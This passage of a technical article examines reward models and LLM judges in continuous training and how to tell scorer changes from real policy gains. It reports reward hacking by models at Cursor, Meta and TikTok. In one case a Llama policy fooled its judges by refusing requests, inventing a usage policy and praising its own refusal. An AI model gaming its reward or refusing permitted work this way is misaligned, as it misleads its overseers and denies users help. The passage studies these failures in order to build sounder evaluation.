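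Cursor also reports A/B results for Composer 1.5. Edits remaining in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. These figures measure the effect of real-time training as a whole, not of either patch, and Cursor gives no margins of error.

If the first figure measures the share of edits that remain, the second loophole could even improve it. Suppose a model makes 60 easy edits, of which 90% remain, and 40 risky ones, of which 50% remain, so 74% remain overall. If it avoids half of the risky edits, the share rises to 80%, but the number of edits that remain falls from 74 to 64.

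Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, where it just earns the model a higher score. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a model that earns more of it is a better model. The GPT-4o update shows that this condition can fail even when the reward includes users' ratings and users in an A/B test like the result. Both of Cursor's loopholes left work undone, which is easier to notice than GPT-4o's flattery.

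The patch for broken tool calls also becomes weaker as tasks get longer. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that one failed call among hundreds of valid ones barely changes the final reward. Cursor therefore added a training signal for the turn where the mistake occurred. The method inserts a hint at that turn, such as a list of available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities for the next tokens. A KL term then trains the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint. The hints change what the policy learns without changing any score, so a revision to them would not appear in a log of rewards alone.

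New loopholes kept appearing. In one synthetic coding task, Composer 2.5 recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. Cursor found such cases with AI monitoring tools.

### Dated reward models at Meta

Meta's pipeline works in larger steps and labels each reward model with the date of its newest data, so readers can see how quickly the models become outdated. Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions of its CharacterFlywheel model, developed between January 2024 and April 2025. The model holds conversations as user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Its main reward comes from a 70-billion-parameter model trained on annotators' choices between responses. As new batches of comparisons arrived, the team trained new reward models on all the data so far.

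The table gives the accuracy of four of these reward models on comparisons that annotators made from recorded conversations. The dates are from 2024.

| Newest training data | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 0.725 | 0.572 | 0.558 | 0.575 |
| October | 0.715 | 0.721 | 0.557 | 0.555 |
| November | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.725 | 0.619 |
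| December | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.754 | 0.742 |

The September model agreed with annotators on 72.5% of comparisons in its own batch, but on only 56% to 58% in the three later batches. When annotators chatted with the characters live, its accuracy on later batches was 50% to 51%, about the same as guessing. Adding the October comparisons to the training data did not improve accuracy on the November or December batches, but accuracy on each batch rose sharply once the training data included that batch.

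Newer models also kept their accuracy on older batches. Nie and colleagues attribute this to keeping the annotation guidelines consistent, with minimal adjustments as the product changed. This is plausible, but they did not test the effect of changing the guidelines. The consistent guidelines also suggest that the reward models became outdated mainly because the conversations and responses changed, rather than the standard for judging them.

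Noisy labels can hide a reward model's progress. In a separate experiment, training raised accuracy from 66.8% to 70.9% on comparisons where three annotators agreed, but accuracy stayed at 59.0% on comparisons with one randomly chosen annotator's label.

Version 12 is a case of overoptimisation in a deployed product. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model preferred version 12's responses to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On internal traffic, the figure was 43.7%. In a seven-day A/B test, engagement breadth rose by 0.05% and engagement depth fell by 2.9%, whereas the previous version had raised them by 4.47% and 18.2%. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the policy towards responses that the reward model could not judge reliably.

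The team then set a ceiling of 65% for reward-model win rates, with 60% as the ideal, and treated a large gap between the two traffic sources as a warning. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within these limits, and engagement rose again. But the ceiling is based on one clear failure among eight post-launch releases, and the team also changed the data and guidelines after version 12. The ceiling also depends on the reward-model version, because with a more accurate reward model, a genuine improvement could have a win rate above 65%.

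The team changed the data and guidelines partly because emoji use rose sharply in versions 11 and 12. The reward model was one possible cause, but the policy can also pick up emojis by imitating earlier turns of the conversation. This happened in one experiment where the team removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it. The average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, so the team now cleans the prompts as well.

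Meta also trained models to predict whether users would continue a conversation or give a thumbs-up, but chose not to use the predictions as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. Users often left an early clarifying question unrated and reacted to the final answer, so the thumbs model learned to score long answers above questions. This is the reverse of the bias in Cursor's edit reward, which had encouraged too many questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, which Nie and colleagues compare to ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. The predictions could also reflect the type of conversation or the user's earlier mood more than the quality of the latest response. Meta uses them only to help rank candidates for rejection sampling, where they have less influence on the policy.

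The engagement figures do not measure whether the conversations benefited users. Breadth is the average share of periods in the test week in which a user engaged at all, and depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once. Someone who keeps chatting out of habit or loneliness raises both. Other measurements were mixed. Character-instruction violations fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, but version 7 scored 50.5% on a difficult mathematics test, against 68.0% for its Llama baseline. The overall gain in engagement is also uncertain, because estimating it requires chaining together the lifts from successive A/B tests.

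### A verbal habit that outlasted its reward

OpenAI traced another unwanted behaviour much more precisely, to a reward signal that encouraged the model to adopt the "Nerdy" personality ChatGPT users could choose. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that this signal also favoured metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%.

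OpenAI began investigating the model's verbal habits in November 2025, after users complained that it was overfamiliar. No evaluation score had collapsed, and no training metric had jumped. A safety researcher who had noticed the model mentioning creatures such as goblins asked the team to include them in the investigation. The increase in these mentions did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when employees and users noticed an even larger one. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

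To find the cause, the team used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare reinforcement-learning responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other responses to the same tasks. The Nerdy reward tended to score the creature responses higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Because the comparison keeps the task the same, it is stronger evidence about a reward than OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update. The creature responses may also have been more playful in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the words themselves raised the scores.

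OpenAI had applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of "goblin" and "gremlin" rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. Reinforcement learning can spread a habit beyond the prompts on which it was rewarded, and reusing the model's responses as training data can reinforce it. OpenAI found many examples of both words in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the team found the cause. Although it never launched with the Nerdy personality, it mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to discourage them with an instruction in Codex's prompt. Reverting a scorer is therefore only a partial rollback if its influence remains in the policy's weights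 or in stored responses that later models learn from.

### A patch and an upgrade at TikTok

TikTok's search team reports both a controlled test of a reward patch and a scorer upgrade that came from outside the training loop. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe*, describe a 7-billion-parameter model that rewrites a user's search query using the last video the user viewed. The team retrained it weekly for more than five months. Its reward comes from the same relevance model that ranks videos in the search engine. Before limits and penalties, the reward is

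$$r = \frac{S_{\text{clicked}}^{1.1}}{S_{\text{ignored}}}\left(\frac{S_{\text{clicked}}}{S_{\text{random}}}\right)^{0.05}$$

where each $S$ is the average relevance of the rewritten query to a group of videos: those that users clicked, those they ignored and a random selection. Because the reward is built from ratios, it is fairly insensitive to scale, and doubling every relevance score would raise it by only 7%.

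During a pilot, the policy learned to write longer queries that covered several possible meanings. The relevance model had a mild bias towards matching words, so the extra terms raised the scores of clicked videos more than those of ignored ones. The scorer also received only the first 30 tokens, so it couldn't detect that more queries were exceeding the limit. Reward metrics kept improving, but separate monitoring of query length and truncation revealed the problem.

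The patch multiplies the reward by $(25/L)^{0.05}$ if a query's length $L$ exceeds 25 tokens, and by 0.98 if the length limit cuts it off. Even a query that reaches the limit loses only about 3% of its reward. Wen and colleagues trained two candidates on the same week of data, one with the penalty and one without. The penalty reduced the share of cut-off queries from 82% to 38% and the average length from 27.6 tokens to 22.9. The effect was probably so large because training uses only the two highest-scoring and two lowest-scoring queries out of 30, so a small penalty can change which queries are used.

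The main reward also rose, from 1.334 to 1.352, but it includes the penalty, and having fewer cut-off queries would by itself account for nearly all of the increase. Average relevance to clicked videos, which doesn't include the penalty, rose from 0.374 to 0.394, so the patch seems to have improved the rewrites, as scored by the relevance model.

In early March, during the five months of weekly updates, TikTok upgraded the relevance model. That week's candidate had trained on the old model's scores but was evaluated with the upgraded model. Its main reward was about 0.07 higher than the deployed policy's, an unusually large lead, while its ratio of clicked to random relevance was about 0.6 lower. Both differences returned to their usual range once later candidates had trained on the new scores, and the team did not need to undo the upgrade.

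The upgrade changed the difference between the candidate's and the deployed policy's scores as well as their absolute levels. Wen and colleagues argue that a change in absolute scores can't mislead their weekly promotion test because the same scorer evaluates both policies, but the comparison cancels only a shared offset. The promotion rule requires improvement on both the main reward and the ratio, so the March candidate should have failed. Yet none of the four rejections the team reports among its 20 candidates matches the March candidate, which apparently went into production.

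## Separating a changed scorer from a better model

Suppose a dashboard shows the mean reward rising from 1.35 to 1.53 on the day a team installs a new scorer and deploys a policy trained on it. The two averages come from different policies and different scorers, so the gain of 0.18 alone doesn't show whether the policy improved. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) calls this problem evaluator-replacement ambiguity. A new evaluator can change a score even when every response stays the same.

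### The cross-scoring table

To separate the two changes, the team can save both policies' responses to the same prompts and score every response with both scorers. The table below shows these scores for the earlier three-response example, where the new scorer swaps the scores of B and C and each policy is the best for its own scorer.

| Policy | Old scorer | New scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 1.35 | 1.11 |
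| New policy | 1.01 | 1.53 |

The dashboard showed only the top-left and bottom-right cells. Changing the scorer first lowers the old policy's average by 0.24, and changing the policy then adds 0.41. Changing the policy first lowers the average by 0.34, and changing the scorer then adds 0.51. (These differences use unrounded averages, so they can be 0.01 off the table.)

The policy's contribution is therefore +0.41 by the new scorer's standard and −0.34 by the old one's. The gap between these figures, 0.75, is the interaction, meaning that the effect of changing the policy depends on which scorer measures it:

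$$I = \sum_y \big(\pi'(y)-\pi(y)\big)\big(r'(y)-r(y)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ and $r$ are the old policy and scorer, and $\pi'$ and $r'$ are the new ones. B gained a point and became more probable, while C lost a point and became less probable, so both add to the interaction. If the new scorer had only added a constant to every score, the interaction would be zero and the gain attributed to the policy would be the same in both orders.

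For two exact optima with the same reference model and the same $\beta$, substituting the earlier formula for $\pi'^*/\pi^*$ gives

$$I = \beta\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi')\big]$$

which is never negative. Training on a different target thus produces a positive interaction whether or not the new target is better. Real training runs tend to move the policy in the same direction, towards responses whose scores rose.

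Averaging the two orders would attribute 0.14 of the gain to the scorer and 0.04 to the policy. These figures add up to the total gain, but they hide the fact that the policy improved under one scorer but not the other. Reporting all four cells keeps that difference visible.

### A common reference for two scales

The two scores in a column compare two policies on one scale, as TikTok's weekly promotion test does. Comparing scores across a row means comparing two scales, which makes sense in the example only because both scorers happen to use the numbers 0, 1 and 2. If the new scorer also added 5 to every score, the old policy's average would rise by 4.76 instead of falling by 0.24, and the dashboard would show a gain of 5.18, but the differences within each column would stay the same.

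A fixed set of responses can serve as a common reference and help detect unannounced scorer changes. In the example, the reference model's responses average 0.70 under the old scorer and 0.80 under the new one, with standard deviations of 0.78 and 0.87. Subtracting the matching reference average from each policy's score reduces the dashboard's gain from 0.18 to 0.08. Dividing by the standard deviation as well removes the remaining gain, because each policy scores 0.83 standard deviations above the reference model on its own scorer. The fixed responses should answer the same prompts as the policies, since a reward model's zero point can vary between prompts.

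Rescaling corrects an offset or a change of scale, but can't undo a change in the order of responses. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how successive versions of three open-weight judges graded the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than Qwen 3.5. A single order-preserving conversion could correct the average, but accounted for less than 8% of the variation between individual proposals. No function of the old score can fully reproduce the new scores, because two proposals with the same old score can receive different new ones.

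After an upgrade, Mistral Small 3.2 wrote a specific rationale for each proposal but gave 93% of them the same score, which left almost no variation to rescale. It was also more lenient on average than its predecessor, but with so little variation, the average is a poor guide to how it would grade any particular proposal.

### Frozen baselines and chained comparisons

A team can also track progress by win rate against a frozen baseline, a policy whose weights never change. For each prompt, a judge chooses between the baseline's answer and the current policy's. This avoids the arbitrary zero point of reward-model scores, but the result still depends on the judge, so the team has to rejudge old comparisons after upgrading it. If the baseline runs behind an API, the team also has to pin it to one dated version.

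Meta's CharacterFlywheel results show how comparing versions with a common baseline can check a chain of smaller comparisons. Nie and colleagues report that, in tests before the public launch, people preferred version 3 to GPT-4o 37.4% of the time and version 7 to GPT-4o 46.2% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these figures imply that version 7 would beat version 3 in about 59% of comparisons. Meta also compared each version with its predecessor. People preferred the newer version 50.2% to 52.5% of the time, while the reward model gave it a win rate of 53.6% to 57.6%.

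Adding the log-odds, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, of each step's win rate $p$ estimates the log-odds of the total win rate. Over the four steps from version 3 to version 7, the human range implies a total win rate between 51% and 60%, consistent with the baseline result, while the reward model's range implies one between 64% and 77%. The calculation is rough, but it shows how a modest excess at each step can add up to a large one.

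A steady bias grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If a judge prefers the newer of two equally good versions 55% of the time, eight rounds imply an 83% win rate over the original, even though the model hasn't improved. Random error grows more slowly, with the square root of the number of rounds. With 1,000 comparisons per round, eight rounds without progress would typically give a chained win rate between 41% and 59%. Deploying only the winning versions adds a further bias, because some of them won partly by chance. Comparing each version directly with the baseline stops errors from passing from one round to the next.

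Chaining also assumes that if a judge prefers A to B and B to C, it will prefer A to C. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that GPT-4-Turbo violated this rule on 4.0% of instructions when the three models clearly differed in quality, and on 8.5% when they were close, as successive checkpoints usually are. GPT-3.5-Turbo violated it on 21% to 23% of instructions in both cases. Averaged over all instructions, with each pair judged in both orders, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among 20 models contained no cycles, but the ranking still depended on which model served as the baseline.

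A very strong or very weak baseline wastes comparisons. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) counts a prompt as informative about two models only if they receive different verdicts against the baseline. When the baseline was OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22 models tested, 45% of comparisons were informative, compared with 61% for the weaker o3 Mini. Reliably detecting a model that wins 55% of the informative comparisons takes 617 of them. Getting that many requires about 1,000 prompts with o3 Mini as the baseline and 1,372 with o3, but the benchmark has only 750.

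In a continuous loop, a baseline that starts near the policy's level eventually becomes too weak, because the policy beats it on almost every prompt. The team can then introduce a stronger baseline and compare several checkpoints against both before retiring the old one. To decide on a single upgrade, the team can skip the baseline and compare the models directly, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend when there are no more than three models.

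### Evaluators outside the loop

Neither column of the cross-scoring table is neutral. The old policy may have learned to exploit the old scorer's errors, which would inflate its 1.35, and the new policy was trained against the new scorer. Each policy would probably win on its own scorer even if users found them equally good. Being newer is also not enough reason to trust the new scorer over the old one. Yang and colleagues ran 18 tests of adjacent upgrades in two families of LLM judges, and only two showed a reliable gain in accuracy, both for the step from 1.7 billion to 4 billion parameters in the Qwen3 family.

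The decision therefore needs an independent evaluator, one that has never supplied the policy's training reward. Another LLM judge is the cheapest option, but it may share the scorer's weaknesses. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), small Qwen3 judges reasoned before grading and supplied the reward for several policies. A much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, had labelled the small judges' training data and later evaluated the policies. The scores it gave them rose slowly at first, then rapidly after 700 to 1,000 training steps.

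Liu and colleagues read 100 responses from a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters and found that it consistently refused the request, invented a usage policy that forbade it, and added an assessment praising the refusal. Changing gpt-oss-120b's prompt to target this pattern didn't help. The pattern also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in training. On a separate benchmark's creative-writing prompts, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama model's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which ranked the Llama model above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini.

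More votes from the same judge add little. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, replacing one vote from Qwen3-1.7B with a majority of five raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the model mostly repeated its errors. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that, in essay grading, each judge scored consistently but with its own directional bias. Averaging a judge's repeated scores reduces random variation but doesn't remove that bias.

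People comparing the two policies' answers blind would probably notice a fabricated refusal, but an answer's appearance can also sway them. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that predictors using only the surface form of answers matched 67.4% of the human votes in the benchmark MT-Bench. If a new policy has learned to write longer or tidier answers, a human preference for it is weak evidence of better content unless annotators also check facts or try out the advice.

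Outcome tests check what happened, such as whether the code ran or whether the customer had to write again, instead of how good the output looked. *CriticHack* (2026) does this for a simulated robot told to open the middle drawer. Its reward model scores eight video frames of each attempt, while a separate evaluation records how often the robot succeeded and how often it acted on the wrong object. Such tests are hard to game but cover only tasks with a checkable result, so human readers still have to judge open-ended writing.

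### Branching a run to test cause

An independent evaluator can show that the new policy is better, but not that the new scorer made it better, because the new policy has usually also had more training, often on fresher prompts. A causal test starts from one checkpoint and trains some copies with the old scorer and others with the new one. Every copy gets the same data and compute, and each scorer is tested with several random seeds. Independent evaluators then judge the resulting policies without knowing which scorer trained them. The copies trained with the old scorer show how much the policy would have improved from further training alone.

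Comparing branches at the same $\beta$ isn't always fair, because a wider spread of scores weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward. The team can first rescale the scores so that both reward models have the same spread on the starting checkpoint's responses, or compare branches at equal KL divergence from that checkpoint.

*CriticHack* compares two rewards in this way, with five runs for each from a shared starting policy. It evaluates every run on the same 512 seeds, which set the conditions of each attempt. The main comparison uses the policy from iteration 40 of every run, so nobody can favour one reward by picking its best-looking checkpoint. The confidence intervals are computed by resampling both the runs and the evaluation seeds, so they reflect variation in both training and testing.

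A comparison between reward models can depend on when training stops. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared policies trained on a fine-tuned reasoning judge and on its off-the-shelf version, using Elo ratings. The policy trained on the fine-tuned judge peaked at 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, when the other policy was at 542. A team therefore needs to choose its evaluation points in advance, preferably more than one.

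Meta has tested other changes by training branches from a shared checkpoint. Nie and colleagues report that in one A/B test, training on prompts from the latest model's traffic raised engagement depth by 10.6% compared with training on older prompts. A scorer change could be tested the same way, but an A/B test of one model from each branch can't measure variation between training seeds, however many users take part.

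The main obstacle is compute. In Liu and colleagues' default set-up, 32 A100 GPUs trained the policy and another 32 ran the reasoning judge. A full run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or about 7,680 GPU-hours, so five seeds for each of two scorers would take about 76,800. Using fewer seeds makes the result less certain. If runs on the same scorer differ by a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the difference between two group means has a standard error of 1.6 points with three runs per group and 1 point with eight.

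Cheaper versions answer narrower questions:

- **No training.** Sample 16 responses to each prompt from the current checkpoint, let each scorer pick its favourite, and ask people to compare the picks when they differ. This shows which responses each scorer would favour at the start, but can't reveal exploits that the policy learns later.
- **Short branches.** A few hundred steps can show early changes in length, tone or accuracy. They would have missed the Llama policy's success with invented refusals, which came much later.
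- **A smaller policy.** This makes more seeds affordable, but the result may not carry over to the production model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) trained the same 8-billion-parameter starting policy with 17 reward models, and results dropped significantly when a reward model's base model or training prompts didn't match the policy's.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Human labels can correct a judge's average even when the judge makes many individual errors. In the simplest case, the judge marks each response right or wrong. Its sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of right responses it marks as right, and its specificity, $q_0$, is the share of wrong ones it marks as wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates both from a calibration set that people have also labelled. If $\theta$ is the policy's true accuracy, the judge will mark a share

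$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

of its responses as right. Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + \hat q_0 - 1}{\hat q_0 + \hat q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose a policy answers correctly 60% of the time, and the old judge, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, marks 66% of its answers correct. A new judge with the same sensitivity but a specificity of 0.9 marks 58% correct, so the dashboard shows a fall of 8 points although the policy hasn't changed. Correcting each figure for its judge's error rates gives 60% in both cases.

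The denominator, Youden's $J$, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that is no better than guessing. A low $J$ magnifies any mistake in the estimated error rates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an example in which correcting two models' scores with one shared set of error rates made the comparison worse. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but raw scores from two judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. The shared correction widened the deficit to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and one had a $J$ of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

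A training loop can create the same problem between two checkpoints of one model. If the policy learns to write wrong answers that the old judge accepts, the judge's specificity on its responses might fall from 0.7 to 0.5. The judge would then accept 74% of the responses, though the policy is still right 60% of the time, and correcting that figure with the old error rates would give 73%. The team therefore has to measure error rates on the checkpoint it is evaluating. When only the judge changes, the team can reuse its labelled responses and run the new judge on them.

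Fiedler finds another estimator, PPI++, more dependable when each model has its own labels:

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y_{\text{cal}} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{test}} - \hat p_{\text{cal}})$$

PPI++ starts with the true accuracy $\bar Y_{\text{cal}}$ on a human-labelled sample, then adjusts for the difference between the judge's averages on the full test and on that sample. The weight $\lambda$ on this adjustment shrinks towards zero when the judge is poor, so the estimate relies more on the human labels. On the biology questions, PPI++ put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 and 13.7 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and $J$ for each model with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when $J$ is low or differs between models.

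### Linking scores when the test changes

Evaluation tests change too, and an old checkpoint may never have answered the newest questions. Score linking, a technique from educational testing, puts results from different tests on one scale. Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Pains*, model the chance that a language model answers question $i$ correctly as

$$P(y_i = 1\mid\theta) = \frac{e^{a_i^\top\theta + d_i}}{1+e^{a_i^\top\theta + d_i}}$$

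where $\theta$ now stands for the model's abilities, $a_i$ for how strongly the question depends on each ability, and $d_i$ for how easy it is. They first fit these values on a group of reference models, then choose a representative set of questions from each dataset and freeze their parameters. When a new dataset arrives, they estimate only its own parameters, so the scale for earlier results doesn't move. A new model answers only the chosen questions, and the formula predicts its results on the rest.

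In experiments covering more than 400 models, the predictions were within 2 to 3 percentage points of full test results with 100 questions per dataset. Re-estimating every parameter each time was no more accurate. But the method needs many reference models. On one of the two test suites, results were unstable with 25 reference models and became reliable at around 100, so a dozen checkpoints descended from the same model are unlikely to be enough.

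Linking also requires consistent grading. If a new LLM judge marks the linking questions more strictly, the questions effectively become harder, but their parameters are frozen, so the model appears to have lost ability. Linking also can't reconcile tests that rank models differently. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) fits a rising curve between ability and expected score for each benchmark. This assumes all benchmarks share one ordering of models, so the method offers an optional correction for exceptions on particular tasks. In the cross-scoring example, the old scorer ranks the old policy first and the new scorer ranks the new policy first, so no single ability scale could fit both columns.

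### What different score patterns show

| Pattern | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| The average jumps at the switch, and so does the new scorer's average on the old policy's saved responses | The scorer changed the number. The jump is not evidence about the policy. |
| The new policy wins under the new scorer and loses under the old one | The policy has moved towards the new target. An independent evaluator has to decide whether it is better. |
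| The new policy wins under both scorers, but independent evaluators see no gain | Improvement is unproven. The scorers may share a weakness, or the evaluation may be too small to detect the gain. |
| The new policy wins under both scorers, in blind human comparisons and on outcome tests | The policy is better on the tasks tested. The cause could be the new scorer, more training or different data. |
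| Each version narrowly beats the one before, but the win rate against a frozen baseline stays flat | The chain of comparisons has probably accumulated bias. It doesn't establish long-term progress. |
| A judge's corrected average rises, but its error rates come from an earlier checkpoint | No conclusion until people label responses from the current checkpoint. |
| Branches on the old and new scorers improve about equally | Further training may explain the gain. Any benefit from the new scorer is too small for this test to detect. |
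| Branches on the new scorer do better with independent evaluators, by more than the variation between seeds explains | The new scorer caused an improvement, for that starting checkpoint and length of training. |

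## Testing a replacement scorer before it supplies rewards

Most of the comparisons above need a policy that has already trained on the new scorer. A team can find many faults sooner by having the candidate scorer grade an anchor set, a fixed collection of responses that every version grades. Zhang and Yang did this for the three open-weight judge upgrades mentioned earlier, using the same prompt and sampling settings. Human reviewers had already rated the soundness of the research proposals in the set and identified their flaws.

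### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang describe version $v$ of a judge as a function that gives proposal $x$ the score

$$s_v(x) = g_v\big(w_v^\top z(x) + b_v\big)$$

Here $z(x)$ lists the judge's assessments of the proposal on criteria such as soundness, evidence and novelty. The weights $w_v$ combine them, $b_v$ is an offset, and the increasing function $g_v$ turns the result into a mark. An upgrade can change any of these. A new offset moves the origin of the scale without reordering the proposals, but new weights can reorder them. If $g_v$ becomes nearly flat, the judge gives almost every proposal the same mark.

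The table shows the results of the three upgrades. Kendall's $\tau$ measures how well two rankings agree, and is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Upgrade | Change in average, in standard deviations | Turnover in the top 30% | $\tau$ between versions | $\tau$ when the old or new version grades twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 0.61 | 0.70, 0.68 |
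| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (interval includes zero) | 39% | 0.51 | 0.70, 0.82 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 0.18 | 0.34, 0.76 |

Some of the turnover is sampling noise. When the same Qwen version graded everything twice, 24% to 29% of its top set changed. But in every upgrade, agreement between the two versions was lower than agreement between repeat runs of either version.

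Qwen's new version mostly shifted all scores by a similar amount. Gemma's average score changed little, but its new version ranked the proposals differently. It was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that reviewers rated lowest and 0.43 more lenient on the third they rated highest. A different ranking changes the training target, but it does not show that the new judge is worse. Here the change was probably an improvement, since Gemma 4's scores tracked the reviewers' soundness ratings more closely than any other judge's in the study.

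Mistral gave 93% of proposals the same score, so its scores barely distinguished between them. Changing the sampling temperature made no difference, but rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored some of the spread. The same model's scores for code had a normal spread, with only 31% on the most common value. A team therefore has to test a judge with the same prompt and kind of task that it will have in production.

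Zhang and Yang also checked whether the versions disagreed because one knew more about the subject. They gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same background facts about each proposal, and the gap between the versions barely narrowed.

### Why one conversion curve can't restore the order

Suppose the old judge gives soundness and novelty equal weight, while the new one gives soundness 80% of the weight and novelty 20%.

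| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 4 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| Q | 5 | 7 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| R | 5 | 8 | 6.5 | 5.6 |

A conversion curve uses only the old score, so it gives P and Q, which both scored 6.0, the same converted score, although the new judge scores them 1.8 points apart. Any rising curve also keeps R above P, as the old judge ranked them, although the new judge reverses that order. A falling curve would correct that pair but reverse pairs that both judges rank the same way, such as Q and R.

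Zhang and Yang prove the general result. If the new weights are a positive multiple of the old ones, $w_n = c\,w_o$, an exact conversion exists:

$$h(s) = g_n\big(c\,(g_o^{-1}(s) - b_o) + b_n\big)$$

If neither set of weights is a multiple of the other and the proposals are varied enough, the judges will rank some pairs in the same order and others in opposite orders, so no rising or falling curve can convert one judge's scores into the other's.

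Even the average gap between the old and new scores can be hard to correct. The old Gemma scored the anchors only from 6 to 8, too narrow a range to fit a reliable line. A line fitted to 24 of the anchors had a slope of 2.5 and widened the average gap on other proposals from 0.06 standard deviations to 0.74. Lines fitted to 80 randomly chosen proposals removed a median of 81% of the average gap for Qwen, but only 25% for Gemma.

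### An audit of about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang base a short test on these failures. It uses 48 anchors: 12 sound, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary proposals. The test takes about 200 calls to the judges, and the questions come in a fixed order.

| Question | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the new judge lost resolution? | More than half its scores share one value, or sound and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Do not deploy it |
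| Has the order changed? | $\tau$ between versions is lower than each version's $\tau$ with itself | Rescore everything with the new judge, or keep the old one |
| Has only the origin moved? | The versions disagree on more than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions | Fit a conversion on the anchors |

The resolution check comes first because a judge's average score means little if the judge no longer distinguishes between responses. The order check comes before any score conversion because correcting the average would hide a change in how responses are ranked without fixing it.

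They then froze the thresholds and audited two pairs of commercial models. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, and the two disagreed on 12.5% of decisions. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than V4 Flash, with 16.7% disagreement. Both new judges still separated sound from flawed proposals, so the audit recommended a conversion in each case. On another 220 proposals, the GPT models disagreed on 33% of decisions, and the conversion reduced this to 19%. The conversion couldn't change which proposals ranked in the top 30%, because it uses a rising curve, which keeps the scores in the same order.

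These trials didn't test the order threshold, because the frozen rule used only the resolution and decision thresholds. On the anchors, $\tau$ between the two GPT versions was 0.85, while the versions' agreement with themselves was 0.89 and 0.92. Applied literally, the order check would have required rescoring for this upgrade and for all three open-weight upgrades. A threshold that nearly every upgrade crosses can't separate serious reorderings from minor ones, so a team has to decide how large a drop it will accept.

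The audit has other limits. Zhang and Yang settled the thresholds after seeing part of their data. The anchors overstated Gemma's shift (0.30 against 0.11) and understated GPT's (0.45 against 0.73). About 24 anchors were enough to diagnose a working judge if they included both sound and flawed examples, but results close to a threshold need a larger sample. Zhang and Yang haven't yet tried the audit on a real switch between model families. In their data, such switches would have replaced 40% to 77% of the top set.

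### What the test set should contain

A newer or larger judge needs the same scrutiny as any other replacement. Yang and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy in any of nine comparisons between successive releases of MiniMax's M2 judges, even before they corrected for multiple tests. From the smallest Qwen3 judge to the largest, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 67.8% on an adversarial benchmark but fell from 77.9% to 76.9% on a broader one. The lack of a significant gain doesn't prove that two judges are equal, but without one a team has no reason to accept the disruption of switching.

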